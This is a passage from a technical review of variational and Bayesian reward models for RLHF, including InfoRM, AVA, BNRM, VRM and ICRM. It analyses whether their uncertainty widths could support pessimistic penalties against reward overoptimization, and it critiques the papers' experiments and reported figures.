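where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the latent vectors of the starting policy's responses. It counts a deviation as large if the starting policy's responses vary little in that direction. If those vectors follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each new response a p-value. Miao and colleagues flag responses with p-values below, for example, 0.01, and treat a rising share of flagged responses as a warning. About 1 percent of the starting policy's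 own responses should fall below that threshold. They found the same pattern with four language models and 15 datasets, but not in the features of an ordinary reward model.

During policy training they subtract a multiple of $D$ from the reward. They claim that this is equivalent to pessimism, which is easiest to see when the reward is linear in $z$. For a single response, the uncertainty term in Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is then proportional to $\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}(z - v)\|$, where $\Sigma_D$ is again computed from the differences between compared responses. Suppose the baseline $v$ is $\mu$, and annotators compared pairs of independent draws from the same population that gave $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. The difference between two such draws has twice the covariance of either, so $\Sigma_D = 2\Sigma$ and the two penalties differ only by a constant factor.

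InfoRM does not meet these conditions exactly. Its decoder is a nonlinear network, and its comparisons come from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, while $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ come from the responses of a model fine-tuned on a different dataset, ShareGPT. The distance therefore measures how unusual a response is for the starting policy, which may differ from how little the comparisons reveal about that response. Compression during training also removes features that did not help predict preferences, so a response with a flaw that never came up in the comparisons can still be close to $\mu$.

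The distance also leaves out the encoder's uncertainty about each response, which is given by the standard deviations it outputs. $\Sigma$ describes only the spread across many responses. Miao and colleagues write the latent vector in the penalty without its noise term, so two responses with the same mean vector and very different standard deviations get the same penalty.

GPT-4 judged the resulting policies. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, a Llama 2 7B policy trained with InfoRM won 58.5 percent of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 13.9 percent. A policy trained with the distance penalty as well did modestly better than one trained with InfoRM alone, winning 28.2 percent and losing 24.2 percent. On harmlessness prompts its lead was larger, 39.2 percent to 16.3 percent.

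### A reward distribution for every token

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behavior. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to text by adapting AVRIL, a method built for general decision problems. In the resulting method, AVA, the latent variable is the reward for each token (a word or part of a word). A reward layer on top of a language model takes in the text up to that token and outputs the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of a normal distribution.

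Another output layer gives a value $Q$ to every possible next token, an estimate of the total reward that follows from choosing it. The value of one token minus the discounted value of the next should equal the reward earned in between. Write $\delta_t$ for that difference, computed from the $Q$ values. When learning from good examples alone, AVA maximizes the sum over tokens of

$$\log B(y_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t}) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p) \;+\; c \,\log q_t(\delta_t).$$

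Here $B$ is a policy that favors tokens with high $Q$, $q_t$ is the reward distribution, $p$ is its prior and $c$ is a weight. The first term makes the example text more probable, and the third makes $\delta_t$ probable under the reward distribution. For comparison data, the objective also makes the rejected response less probable, and an extra term raises the mean reward at the end of the chosen response above that of the rejected one.

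The annotators' choices therefore directly affect the $Q$ values and the mean rewards. They affect $\sigma_t$ only through $\log q_t(\delta_t)$, which favors a larger $\sigma_t$ when $\mu_t$ is far from $\delta_t$. $\sigma_t$ reflects disagreement between two output layers of the same network. If both layers overrate a response in the same way, this term does not make $\sigma_t$ large.

Cai and colleagues then train the policy to maximize the sum of expected rewards. The expectation of a normal distribution is its mean, so this objective does not depend on $\sigma_t$.

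Cai and colleagues used small reward models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and BART with 140 million. Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher reward, was higher with AVA than with Bradley-Terry on all three datasets. The largest improvement was on helpfulness with BART, from 67.6 to 74.8 percent, and the smallest was on harmlessness with GPT-2, from 70.0 to 70.3 percent. The policies trained with these reward models improved little. After reinforcement learning on helpfulness prompts, the AVA policy beat the Bradley-Terry policy in 1.8 percent of comparisons, lost in 1.0 percent and tied in the rest. On summarization it won 18.5 percent and lost 15.2 percent. Cai and colleagues state in their reproducibility checklist that they did not test any differences for statistical significance.

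### BNRM: a score built from non-negative factors

The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) treats a reward as a sum of separate contributions, none of which can be negative. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, borrowed the idea from topic models, which describe a document as a mixture of a few subjects. BNRM scores a response in five steps:

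1. A language model reads the prompt and response and outputs a feature vector.
2. Small networks turn this vector into two numbers for each of 1,024 factors, a size $a_k \ge 0$ and a shape $\kappa_k \ge 1$. The size passes through a function that replaces negative values with zero, so many factors can be switched off completely.
3. The model draws each factor from a Weibull distribution, $\theta_k = \lambda_k\,(-\log(1-u_k))^{1/\kappa_k}$, where $u_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and the scale $\lambda_k$ is proportional to $a_k$. A Weibull variable is never negative, and a larger shape concentrates it more tightly around its mean.
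4. The model draws 1,024 global weights $\Phi_k$ from Weibull distributions too. Their parameters are the same for every prompt and response.
5. The reward is $r = \sum_k \theta_k \Phi_k + b$, with a constant $b \ge 0$ that cancels in comparisons.

The loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \eta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_\theta + \mathrm{KL}_\Phi\big), \qquad \eta = 10^{-5}.$$

Every factor and weight has a Gamma prior with both parameters equal to 1. With this $\eta$, even 1,000 nats of divergence from the priors would add only 0.01 to the loss, so the priors have very little influence on the widths. The KL divergence is taken from the Weibull distribution to the prior in the published equations, but in the opposite direction in the pseudocode.

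If a factor has a mean of 2 for some response and its global weight has a mean of 0.5, it contributes 1 point to the score on average. If the weight is close to zero, the factor contributes almost nothing however active it is, and Duan and colleagues expect training to suppress misleading features in this way. But a factor that signals a bad response cannot subtract from the score. For example, when they had GPT-5 describe what strongly activates factor 343, it described mishandled safety, including refusals of harmless requests. The factor's top example is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. With an activation of 0.97 and a weight of 0.030, the factor adds about 0.03 to that refusal's reward.

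BNRM also implies a standard deviation for each reward, although Duan and colleagues never compute it. If all the factors and weights are independent and every shape parameter is 2, each factor and weight has a standard deviation equal to 52 percent of its mean. A product $\theta_k\Phi_k$ with a mean of 1 then has a standard deviation of 0.79. A reward of 3 has the same standard deviation if it comes from nine equal contributions, but 2.36 if it comes from a single factor.

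The standard deviation therefore grows with the score. If the shapes vary little between responses, and two responses use the same mix of factors at different strengths, the stronger one gets a higher mean and a proportionally higher standard deviation. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation then multiplies both scores by the same number, so their order stays the same unless that number is negative. A response that activates no factors gets a standard deviation of almost zero, even if it is unlike anything in the training data.

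Duan and colleagues describe the spread of $\theta$ as aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of $\Phi$ as epistemic. Since $\Phi$ has the same distribution for every response, an unfamiliar response gets more epistemic uncertainty only if it activates the uncertain weights more strongly.

### How well BNRM scores, and what happens to policies

BNRM improves accuracy substantially with small models. Duan and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. With Gemma 2B as the base, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8 percent for Bradley-Terry to 74.2 percent for BNRM. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, it rose from 64.5 to 72.5 percent. The newer Gemma 2 2B gained less, rising from 75.7 to 79.7 percent on RewardBench. A strong 8-billion-parameter reward model improved from 92.5 to 93.6 percent.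 BNRM does not always outperform InfoRM, which reached 80.7 percent on RewardBench with Gemma 2 2B and 400,000 comparisons, compared with 79.5 percent for BNRM.

Duan and colleagues list different learning rates for BNRM and the baselines, which complicates the comparison. The rates are $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for BNRM and $10^{-5}$ for the baselines in the runs with the Gemma models, and they differ tenfold for the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the gain and faster convergence the paper reports may come from the higher learning rate.

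BNRM's rewards also depend less on response length. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. Accuracy rose only from 33.6 to 36.3 percent, which is still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. BNRM still scores the worse response higher in nearly two thirds of these pairs, so weakening the overall correlation with length did not remove the bias toward longer, better formatted responses.

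The best-of-N experiment comes closest to measuring overoptimization. Duan and colleagues drew up to 405 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, used each reward model to select among them, and scored the selections with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With Gemma 2 2B, BNRM's selections got the highest gold scores and Bradley-Terry's the lowest, although Bradley-Terry's learned scores for its own selections were the highest. BNRM's selections were made without any penalty for uncertainty. The optimization pressure was moderate, at about 5 nats of KL divergence, compared with about 10 in the largest best-of-N tests of Gao and colleagues. The gold model was also trained on Unified-Feedback, so this test could miss biases that the gold and reward models both learned from its labels.

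For reinforcement learning, Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies on 20,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this purpose. They then measured accuracy on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, reading, coding and general knowledge. The average scores they printed for the starting policies do not match the benchmark scores in the same table:

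| Policy | Start, printed | Start, recomputed | After BNRM | Gain, printed | Gain, recomputed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.83 | 67.51 | 74.98 | 12.15 | 7.47 |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B SFT | 55.68 | 62.08 | 62.25 | 6.57 | 0.17 |

BNRM's averages in the table are correct, but every other average is too low. With the averages corrected, four of the five competing methods did better than BNRM on the second policy, averaging between 62.6 and 63.9.

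Two benchmarks account for 94 percent of the recomputed gain on the first policy. Accuracy rose from 32.6 to 72.0 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and from 66.5 to 83.3 percent on RACE, a reading test. The other six benchmarks rose by 0.6 points on average. Training on 20,000 prompts is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the TriviaQA gain seems more likely to come from a change in how the model formats its answers. These benchmarks measure the finished policy's abilities, so they do not show whether the learned reward kept rising while a gold reward fell.

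Duan and colleagues also cite a human evaluation and results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, as evidence that BNRM reduces reward hacking. These results can show that people or an automatic judge prefer the resulting answers, but not that the reward model's uncertainty estimates were accurate, because the reward did not use them.

### VRM and uncertain priorities

People may care most about safety when judging a response to a dangerous request, and about truthfulness when judging an answer to a factual question. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models this with two sets of latent variables. The first is a list of weights $w$ for objectives such as honesty and helpfulness. The weights are positive, sum to one and follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters the encoder computes from the prompt alone. The second is a vector $z$ of features such as coherence. This vector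 follows a normal distribution with independent coordinates, and the encoder uses both the prompt and the response for it.

A decoder turns $w$ and $z$ into a reward. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for one random draw, plus KL terms for $w$ and for the features of both responses. These KL terms have the standard weight of 1 in the published objective. An additional term pulls $w$ towards the criteria on which the preferred response scored highest. The scores come from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on separate criteria.

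A simplified example shows the uncertainty that $w$ can express. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of scores on two objectives, and the weights $w$ follow a Dirichlet distribution with both parameters equal to 2. A response that scores 3 on both objectives gets a reward of 3 for any weights. A response that scores 5 and 1 also has a mean reward of 3, but with a standard deviation of 0.89. A penalty on this spread would favor the balanced response. That could be sensible if the model has seen too few comparisons to know what people want for this prompt. If it has seen plenty and people disagree, the spread is aleatoric. The encoder's output does not distinguish these two cases.

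Liu and colleagues train the policy with PPO on the reward itself, without such a penalty. At 4 billion parameters, their reward model reached 92.4 percent accuracy on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, compared with 89.0 percent for an ordinary reward model. Policies improved on most tests. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 55.3 to 65.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.4 to 84.0 percent for Qwen3-8B. However, Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another automatic benchmark, fell from 55.3 to 52.0 percent.

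They also offer a theoretical reason for the better accuracy, a bound on the error rate for new comparisons. It adds to the training error a term of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $D$ is the total KL divergence from the priors, summed over all of them. Liu and colleagues write that a large enough sample makes this term small. But $D$ grows with $N$. If the divergence averages 0.5 nats per comparison, then $D = 0.5N$ and the term is 0.5 for any amount of data. Random guessing has an error rate of 0.5 too, so the bound is informative only if the encoder's outputs stay very close to the priors. In any case it concerns how often the model ranks two responses correctly, and a model can rank well with widths that are far too narrow.

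### Regularization, sparsity and uncertainty

None of the four systems subtracts its posterior width from the reward during policy training:

| System | Latent variables | Encoder input | Reward during policy training | Width subtracted? | Calibration of the width measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Feature vector (normal) | Prompt and response | Decoded score; the 2025 version also subtracts the distance from the starting policy's responses | No | Not in the main experiments, which compare the distance with GPT-4's labels |
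| AVA | Reward for each token (normal) | Text up to that token | Sum of the mean rewards | No | No |
| BNRM | Factors and global weights (Weibull) | Prompt and response for the factors; none for the weights | Factors times weights, plus a constant | No | No |
| VRM | Objective weights (Dirichlet) and features (normal) | Prompt for the weights; prompt and response for the features | Score decoded from both | No | No |

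Duan and colleagues write that BNRM's Bayesian treatment "naturally calibrates uncertainty", but they report no coverage figures and no comparison between widths and errors.

The improved policies therefore owe nothing to lower scores for uncertain responses. The widths can still have an indirect effect, because sampling during training changes the average score that the model learns. Suppose noise with a small variance $v$ enters a score difference $\Delta$. The average loss is then approximately

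$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \frac{v}{2}\,\sigma(\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big).$$

The extra term is largest for close comparisons. Training can reduce it by separating the scores or by reducing the noise, but the KL term discourages reducing the noise. This is a form of regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. It can improve the average score even if $v$ is unrelated to the model's actual errors.

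For BNRM, the design of the scoring layer seems to matter more than the priors. Duan and colleagues varied the KL weight and found the worst overall results at $10^{-6}$, a tenth of their preferred value. Even at that weight, accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7 percent, compared with 72.5 percent in BNRM's main results and 64.5 percent for Bradley-Terry. The gain over Bradley-Terry on that benchmark must therefore come mainly from the non-negative factors, the sampling noise or the higher learning rate. A version with the same factors and no noise would help to separate these, but they do not report one. Instead, they report that in 25.5 percent of RewardBench comparisons, the global weights correct a ranking that the factors alone would get wrong. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the factors and weights were trained together and there is no reason to expect the factors to rank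 well on their own.

The ablation of VRM is just as inconclusive. Liu and colleagues removed the term that uses GPT-4's separate scores and saw no noticeable drop in accuracy, which rules out that extra supervision as the main source of the gain. The ablation does not show whether the sampling, the KL terms or the additional layers are responsible.

Cai and colleagues removed the prior and the link between rewards and $Q$ values together, and accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 9.5 points. But this takes out both everything that trains the reward distribution beyond its mean and the main connection between the reward layer and the policy, so removing either could have caused the drop. Their ablation table also reports, without explanation, identical accuracies to two decimal places in five of six columns for the version without reward weighting and the version without the extra comparison term.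 Two other rows also match in five columns.

InfoRM is the most useful contrast because Miao and colleagues compared it with ensembles that do penalize uncertainty. On Llama 2 7B and the helpfulness prompts, InfoRM without any penalty won 48.7 percent of comparisons with an ensemble that used the variance penalty, and lost 15.6 percent. Here, learning a better representation helped more than penalizing uncertainty in an ordinary one. But on harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM did worse than an ordinary reward model whose policy training included a KL penalty, winning 29.7 percent of comparisons and losing 37.8 percent.

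A direct test of the uncertainty would train two policies against the same fixed reward model, one on the average score and the other on that score minus a multiple of the width. A third policy could be trained with the same widths shuffled among the responses to each prompt. If the third policy did as well as the second, the benefit would come from the size of the penalties and not from which responses received them. The published comparisons for AVA, BNRM and VRM include no such test, and the nearest equivalent for InfoRM uses the distance from the starting policy's responses instead of the width.

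## What the training objective makes the stated uncertainty mean

A variational reward model outputs a distribution for each response, which its designers usually call a posterior. For a pessimistic penalty to work, this distribution must be wide when the comparisons contain little information about the response. Whether training makes it wide in those cases depends on which unknown quantity the loss treats as random and on the weight of the KL term.

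### A posterior over reward functions, or over one response

Suppose the reward is $\theta$ times a single feature, such as how much a response exceeds the average length, and the posterior for $\theta$ given the comparisons has a standard deviation of 0.1. A response with a feature value of 1 then has a reward uncertainty of 0.1, and one with a value of 10 has an uncertainty of 1. The very long response gets this larger uncertainty without anyone having to label it. More comparisons narrow the posterior for $\theta$, which reduces both uncertainties. The posterior for $\theta$ is a posterior over the reward function given the dataset, and its width measures epistemic uncertainty.

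InfoRM and BNRM attach separate latent variables to each response. In InfoRM, with A as the preferred response in each pair, the joint probability of latent variables and labels is

$$\prod_{\text{pairs}} p(z_A)\,p(z_B)\,\sigma\big(g(z_A) - g(z_B)\big).$$

A response that no annotator has compared appears in none of the $\sigma$ factors. With the decoder $g$ held fixed, its exact posterior is therefore the prior, a standard normal distribution, whatever its text. The same holds for BNRM's factors. Duan and colleagues start from a general formula in which the distribution of the factors depends on the response, but they then adopt a Gamma prior that does not. Even for a pair in the training set, the exact posterior depends on which response won and not on the text of either.

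A useful encoder must give different outputs for different texts, so it cannot be approximating this posterior. The ELBO also shows this. The prior treats both responses in a pair alike, so without the label the model gives each a 50 percent chance of winning, and $\log p(D)$ is −0.69 per comparison. At $\eta = 1$ no encoder can raise the ELBO above that value, which a model that ignores the text already reaches. If an encoder predicts well enough to bring the average fit term to −0.56, its KL term must be at least 0.13 nats, which cancels the gain. An informative encoder can improve the training objective only if $\eta$ is below 1.

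The encoder's output is better described as a regularized feature with noise added. Suppose that shifting a latent coordinate by a small amount $\epsilon$ from its best value raises the prediction loss by $\tfrac12 c\,\epsilon^2$. Noise with standard deviation $s$ then costs $\tfrac12 c s^2$ on average, and adding the KL term and minimizing over $s$ gives

$$s^2 = \frac{\eta}{\eta + c}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, a coordinate with $c = 0.9$ has a width of 0.32 and one with $c = 0.1$ has a width of 0.71. The width is small where precision helps predict the labels. The formula does not include the number of similar comparisons in the dataset.

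BNRM's global weights do have a posterior given the whole dataset, but it is the same for every response.

### What the KL weight does to the width

Let $L(z)$ be the likelihood of the observed label. The loss with KL weight $\eta$ is $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log L(z)] + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. It has the same form as the adversary's problem that Hahami and colleagues solved, with $-\log L(z)$ in place of the reward and $\eta$ in place of $\beta$, so the best possible $q$ is the tempered posterior $q^* \propto p(z)\,L(z)^{1/\eta}$. This is the exact posterior for a dataset in which each label occurs $1/\eta$ times.

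For example, take a standard normal prior and one measurement with a value of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The tempered posterior has mean $1/(1+\eta)$ and variance $\eta/(1+\eta)$:

| KL weight η | Copies of the measurement | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.909 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.990 | 0.100 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.99999 | 0.003 |

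In the last row, which uses BNRM's $\eta$, the correct posterior mean of 0.5 lies 158 stated standard deviations from the stated mean.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label is less informative about the size of a reward difference when the preference is clear. For a reward difference with a standard normal prior and $\eta = 10^{-5}$, the tempered posterior centers near 9.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.3 if annotators always pick A. If they split evenly, it centers on zero with a standard deviation of 0.006. The standard deviation is about 50 times larger when annotators agree, so a penalty on it would be largest for the clearest preferences.

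A published $\eta$ is also hard to interpret without knowing how the code adds up the terms. The ELBO for $M$ comparisons contains $M$ fit terms, KL terms for every response's own latent variables, and a single KL term for any global ones. Code that averages the loss over comparisons should therefore divide the global KL term by $M$. If it adds $\eta$ times the whole global term, the effective weight is $\eta M$. With BNRM's $\eta$ of $10^{-5}$, the KL term for its global weights would then have an effective weight of 0.4 with 40,000 comparisons and 4 with 400,000. An effective weight above 1 makes the distribution too wide. Taken literally, Duan and colleagues' equation for the whole dataset gives the same term a weight of $10^{-5}$. The KL term for the per-response factors has a weight of $10^{-5}$ on either reading, provided the code sums it over the 1,024 factors. If the code averages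 over them, the weight falls to about $10^{-8}$.

### ICRM and its confidence score

Variational In-Context Reward Modeling (ICRM) has the easiest loss to analyze of the reward models, because its optimum has an exact formula. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) designed ICRM to let users change its standards without retraining, and describe it in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. The prompt includes $N$ demonstrations, each a pair of responses marked "chosen" and "rejected", and the model scores a new response by the standard they illustrate.

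The latent variable $z$ is the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B. The network outputs two numbers for each response, a utility $u$ and a confidence score $s$, and combines them into a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$q(z) = \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,\,(1-\mu)\tau\big), \qquad \mu = \sigma(u_A - u_B), \qquad \tau = \mathrm{softplus}(s_A) + \mathrm{softplus}(s_B) + 1,$$

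where $\mathrm{softplus}(s) = \log(1+e^s)$ keeps the confidence positive. The mean $\mu$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. The total confidence $\tau$ sets the width, since the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(\tau+1)$.

If the annotator preferred A, the loss is

$$-\big[\psi(\mu\tau) - \psi(\tau)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Beta}(a_0, b_0)\big).$$

The bracket equals the average of $\log z$ under $q$. Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Hong and colleagues set $a_0 = b_0 = 1$, which makes the prior uniform. The KL weight is $\eta = \lambda/N$, so the prior has less influence when the prompt contains more demonstrations.

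Their Theorem 3.2 gives the values that minimize this loss for a single comparison:

$$\tau^* = a_0 + b_0 + \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{a_0 + 1/\eta}{a_0 + b_0 + 1/\eta}.$$

The proof is the tempering argument. The likelihood of the label is $z$, and multiplying a Beta prior by $z^{1/\eta}$ gives another Beta distribution with $1/\eta$ added to its first parameter. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $N = 8$, $1/\eta$ is 80, $\tau^*$ is 82 and $\mu^*$ is 81/82, or 0.988.

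Hong and colleagues conclude that this prevents overoptimization of the reward model. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can keep lowering its loss by widening the score difference on a pair it already ranks correctly, whereas ICRM's loss is lowest at a finite difference, here 4.4 points. But this limit applies only to comparisons in the training data. The theorem does not bound the utility of responses unlike any in that data, where overoptimization mainly arises.

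### Calibration and reinforcement learning with ICRM

The calibration experiment measures how closely ICRM follows mixed demonstrations. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on a fraction $r$ of the demonstrations, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and measured the share of new pairs about moral dilemmas in which ICRM chose the normally rejected response. Their calibration error is the average gap between this share and $r$. It was 0.099 with 8 demonstrations and 0.076 with 64, lower than for an ordinary language model acting as judge.

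This measure does not depend on $\tau$, since the model always chooses the response with the higher utility. It also differs from calibration in the usual sense. If 70 percent of the demonstrations are reversed, a model could reasonably give the reversed choice a probability of 0.7 in every new pair. It would then make the reversed choice every time, and its error on this measure would be 0.3. Over all eleven values of $r$, such a model would score about 0.18, worse than ICRM.

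For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues used the reward

$$R = \mathrm{softplus}(s) \times u.$$

A policy with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems, with eight demonstrations of correct and incorrect reasoning in ICRM's prompt. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 37.2 percent to 53.8 percent with ICRM at $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 50.2 percent at $\lambda = 0.5$. An ordinary reward model gave 51.4 percent, and a program that checks the final answer gave 50.4 percent. With 500 test problems, each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so ICRM's lead over the ordinary reward model could be chance. The two reward models also had different bases, with 4 billion parameters for ICRM and 8 billion for the ordinary model.

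Multiplying utility by confidence pulls uncertain scores towards zero. This lowers positive scores but raises negative ones, so it is not a pessimistic penalty. The zero point of the utilities is arbitrary, as with any Bradley-Terry score. For example, a response with utility 1 and confidence 40 gets a reward of 40, and one with utility 1.5 and confidence 20 gets 30. If all utilities were 3 points lower, the rewards would be −80 and −30, and the order would reverse.

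### The same confidence for every pair

Theorem 3.2 assumes that the annotator's choice is certain, but it extends easily to pairs on which annotators disagree. If a share $p$ of them prefer A, the average loss contains $p \log z + (1-p)\log(1-z)$ in place of $\log z$. The same argument then gives the optimum

$$\mathrm{Beta}\Big(a_0 + \frac{p}{\eta},\; b_0 + \frac{1-p}{\eta}\Big).$$

The total confidence is still $a_0 + b_0 + 1/\eta$. It depends neither on $p$ nor on how many similar comparisons the dataset contains. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $N = 8$, it is 82 for every pair:

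| Share preferring A | Optimal distribution | Total confidence | Standard deviation of the probability | Standard deviation of the reward difference |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | Beta(41, 41) | 82 | 0.055 | 0.22 |
| 75% | Beta(61, 21) | 82 | 0.048 | 0.26 |
| 100% | Beta(81, 1) | 82 | 0.012 | 1.29 |

The reward difference in the last column is $\log\big(z/(1-z)\big)$. Its width is greatest for the pair on which everyone agrees, where the width of the probability is smallest. Both widths vary only because $p$ varies.

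Under Bayes' rule, the posterior depends on how many annotators labelled the pair. With a uniform prior, it is Beta(4, 2) if three out of four preferred A and Beta(301, 101) if 300 out of 400 did, so the parameters sum to 6 in the first case and 402 in the second. ICRM's optimum is Beta(61, 21) in both cases, as if 80 annotators had labelled the pair. Each demonstration in the prompt adds 10 to the sum of the parameters, whether or not it is relevant to the pair.

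A network that reached this optimum would have no amortization gap, and its $\tau$ would carry no information for a given number of demonstrations. If it reached 82 by giving every response the same confidence score, the reward $R$ would be a fixed multiple of the utility, so both would rank responses in the same order.

### The critique of evidential deep learning

ICRM's loss belongs to a family used in evidential deep learning, which researchers on image classification have debated since 2022. Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a distribution over class probabilities in one pass, usually a Dirichlet, which with two classes is a Beta. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argued that no loss of this type gives a network an incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty correctly. The training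 data contain labels but no examples of correct uncertainty. Without a KL term, the loss is lowest when the output distribution expresses complete certainty. With one, the loss contains a separate prior for each training example, so the prior's influence never fades as data accumulate. Reducing the KL weight as the dataset grows would narrow the distributions, but the researcher's schedule, rather than the evidence about a given input, would then determine the uncertainty.

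Two of the three theorems by Bengs and colleagues have faulty proofs. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, traced the errors to the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point, which Bengs and colleagues took to be zero when it is minus infinity. One theorem fails after the correction. Shen and colleagues replaced the other with a stronger result. For any positive KL weight, the optimal Dirichlet's parameters are the true class probabilities divided by the weight, plus the prior's parameters, however large the dataset. The formula for mixed labels above is the two-class case of this result. The result covers a loss published by Joo and colleagues in 2020, on which Hong and colleagues modelled ICRM's loss.

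The simulations of Bengs and colleagues differ from this theorem, apparently because of how they summed the KL term. The entropy of the fitted distribution fell by about 1.7 bits for most tenfold increases in data, as it does for an exact posterior, and it depended almost entirely on the ratio of the sample size to the KL weight. A single KL term for the whole dataset would produce this result, but a separate term for each observation would not.

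Shen and colleagues also tested the prediction on real images, training networks on datasets of increasing size. Accuracy rose with dataset size, but the stated epistemic uncertainty on new images stayed almost constant. Hong and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations but not the number of training comparisons, so they report no equivalent test for ICRM.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to ICRM's design. They trained small networks with a Beta output on a problem with one input and two classes, where the true probability followed a known curve. For comparison, they drew 100 training sets, trained an ordinary network on each and measured how much the predictions varied. The Beta networks' 95 percent intervals differed substantially from this variation, most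 of all in the half of the input range with no training data. The KL weight was 0.01, close to ICRM's 0.0125 with eight demonstrations. Other weights from 0.001 to 0.5 did not bring the intervals much closer to the variation between the ordinary networks. Jürgens and colleagues describe the KL weight as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole.

### Arguments that the width is still useful

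Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend these methods in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They accept that the stated uncertainty does not vanish with more data, but argue that it measures uncertainty about class probabilities under one fixed network. They treat the loss as generalized Bayesian updating, in which the inverse of the KL weight sets how much each label counts. In their experiments, the stated uncertainty rose as they corrupted images with noise, snow or pixelation. It also agreed closely with two other measures of the same uncertainty, but this was expected because they computed all three from the same Dirichlet parameters. When they used it to separate familiar images from photographs of house numbers, it scored 92.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 6 between runs, compared with 85.0 for the best earlier evidential method.

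This type of test requires only that unfamiliar inputs get larger widths than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential methods do well on it. A pessimistic penalty requires something similar, because a researcher can correct errors of scale by changing the penalty's coefficient. A width can therefore be useful even if it is not the width of a posterior.

Real networks also stop short of the optimum, and the shortfall may contain information. If ICRM's confidence scores start near zero, $\tau$ starts at about 2.4 and has to rise to 82 during training. Hong and colleagues trained for 512 steps, one pass through the data. Confidence may have risen further for common types of response, which would leave rare types with wider distributions. But the network could equally learn to raise its confidence for all inputs together, which is the simplest way to fit a target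 that never varies. Any useful differences would also depend on when training stopped, and longer training could erase them.

ICRM's ablation provides some support for the KL term. With 32 demonstrations on a safety dataset, the calibration error was 0.26 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, 0.25 for ICRM's loss without the KL term, 0.14 with the KL term at a fixed weight of 0.1, and 0.10 with the weight $\lambda/N$. With four demonstrations, the fixed weight did better than $\lambda/N$ (0.20 compared with 0.24). The KL term therefore improves how the model responds to mixed demonstrations. This error depends only on the utilities, so the improvement shows that the KL term regularizes the utilities well but provides no evidence about the widths.

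Shen and colleagues propose changing the target instead. They trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. That spread does shrink as data accumulate, and the final network still needs only one pass per input, although all the other networks must be trained first. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard image datasets, the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and its own mistakes. The same approach would give an amortized reward model a target that reflects how much data it has. ICRM's loss has no such target, and training a policy against ICRM's widths would favor responses that combine a high score with high confidence, including responses for which ICRM's training never tested either number.

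## Measurements of the amortization gap and of overconfident inference networks

A network's output for a particular input can differ from the true posterior, even when that posterior is well defined. Researchers who build generative models of images have measured how much of this error comes from the network and how much from the simple shape of the distribution it has to output. Scientists who use networks to fit simulators can test for error more directly, because they know the true parameters behind every simulated dataset and can count how often the stated intervals contain them. Neither group studied reward models, so their results show what kinds of error to expect in RLHF but not how large those errors are.

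### Splitting the error

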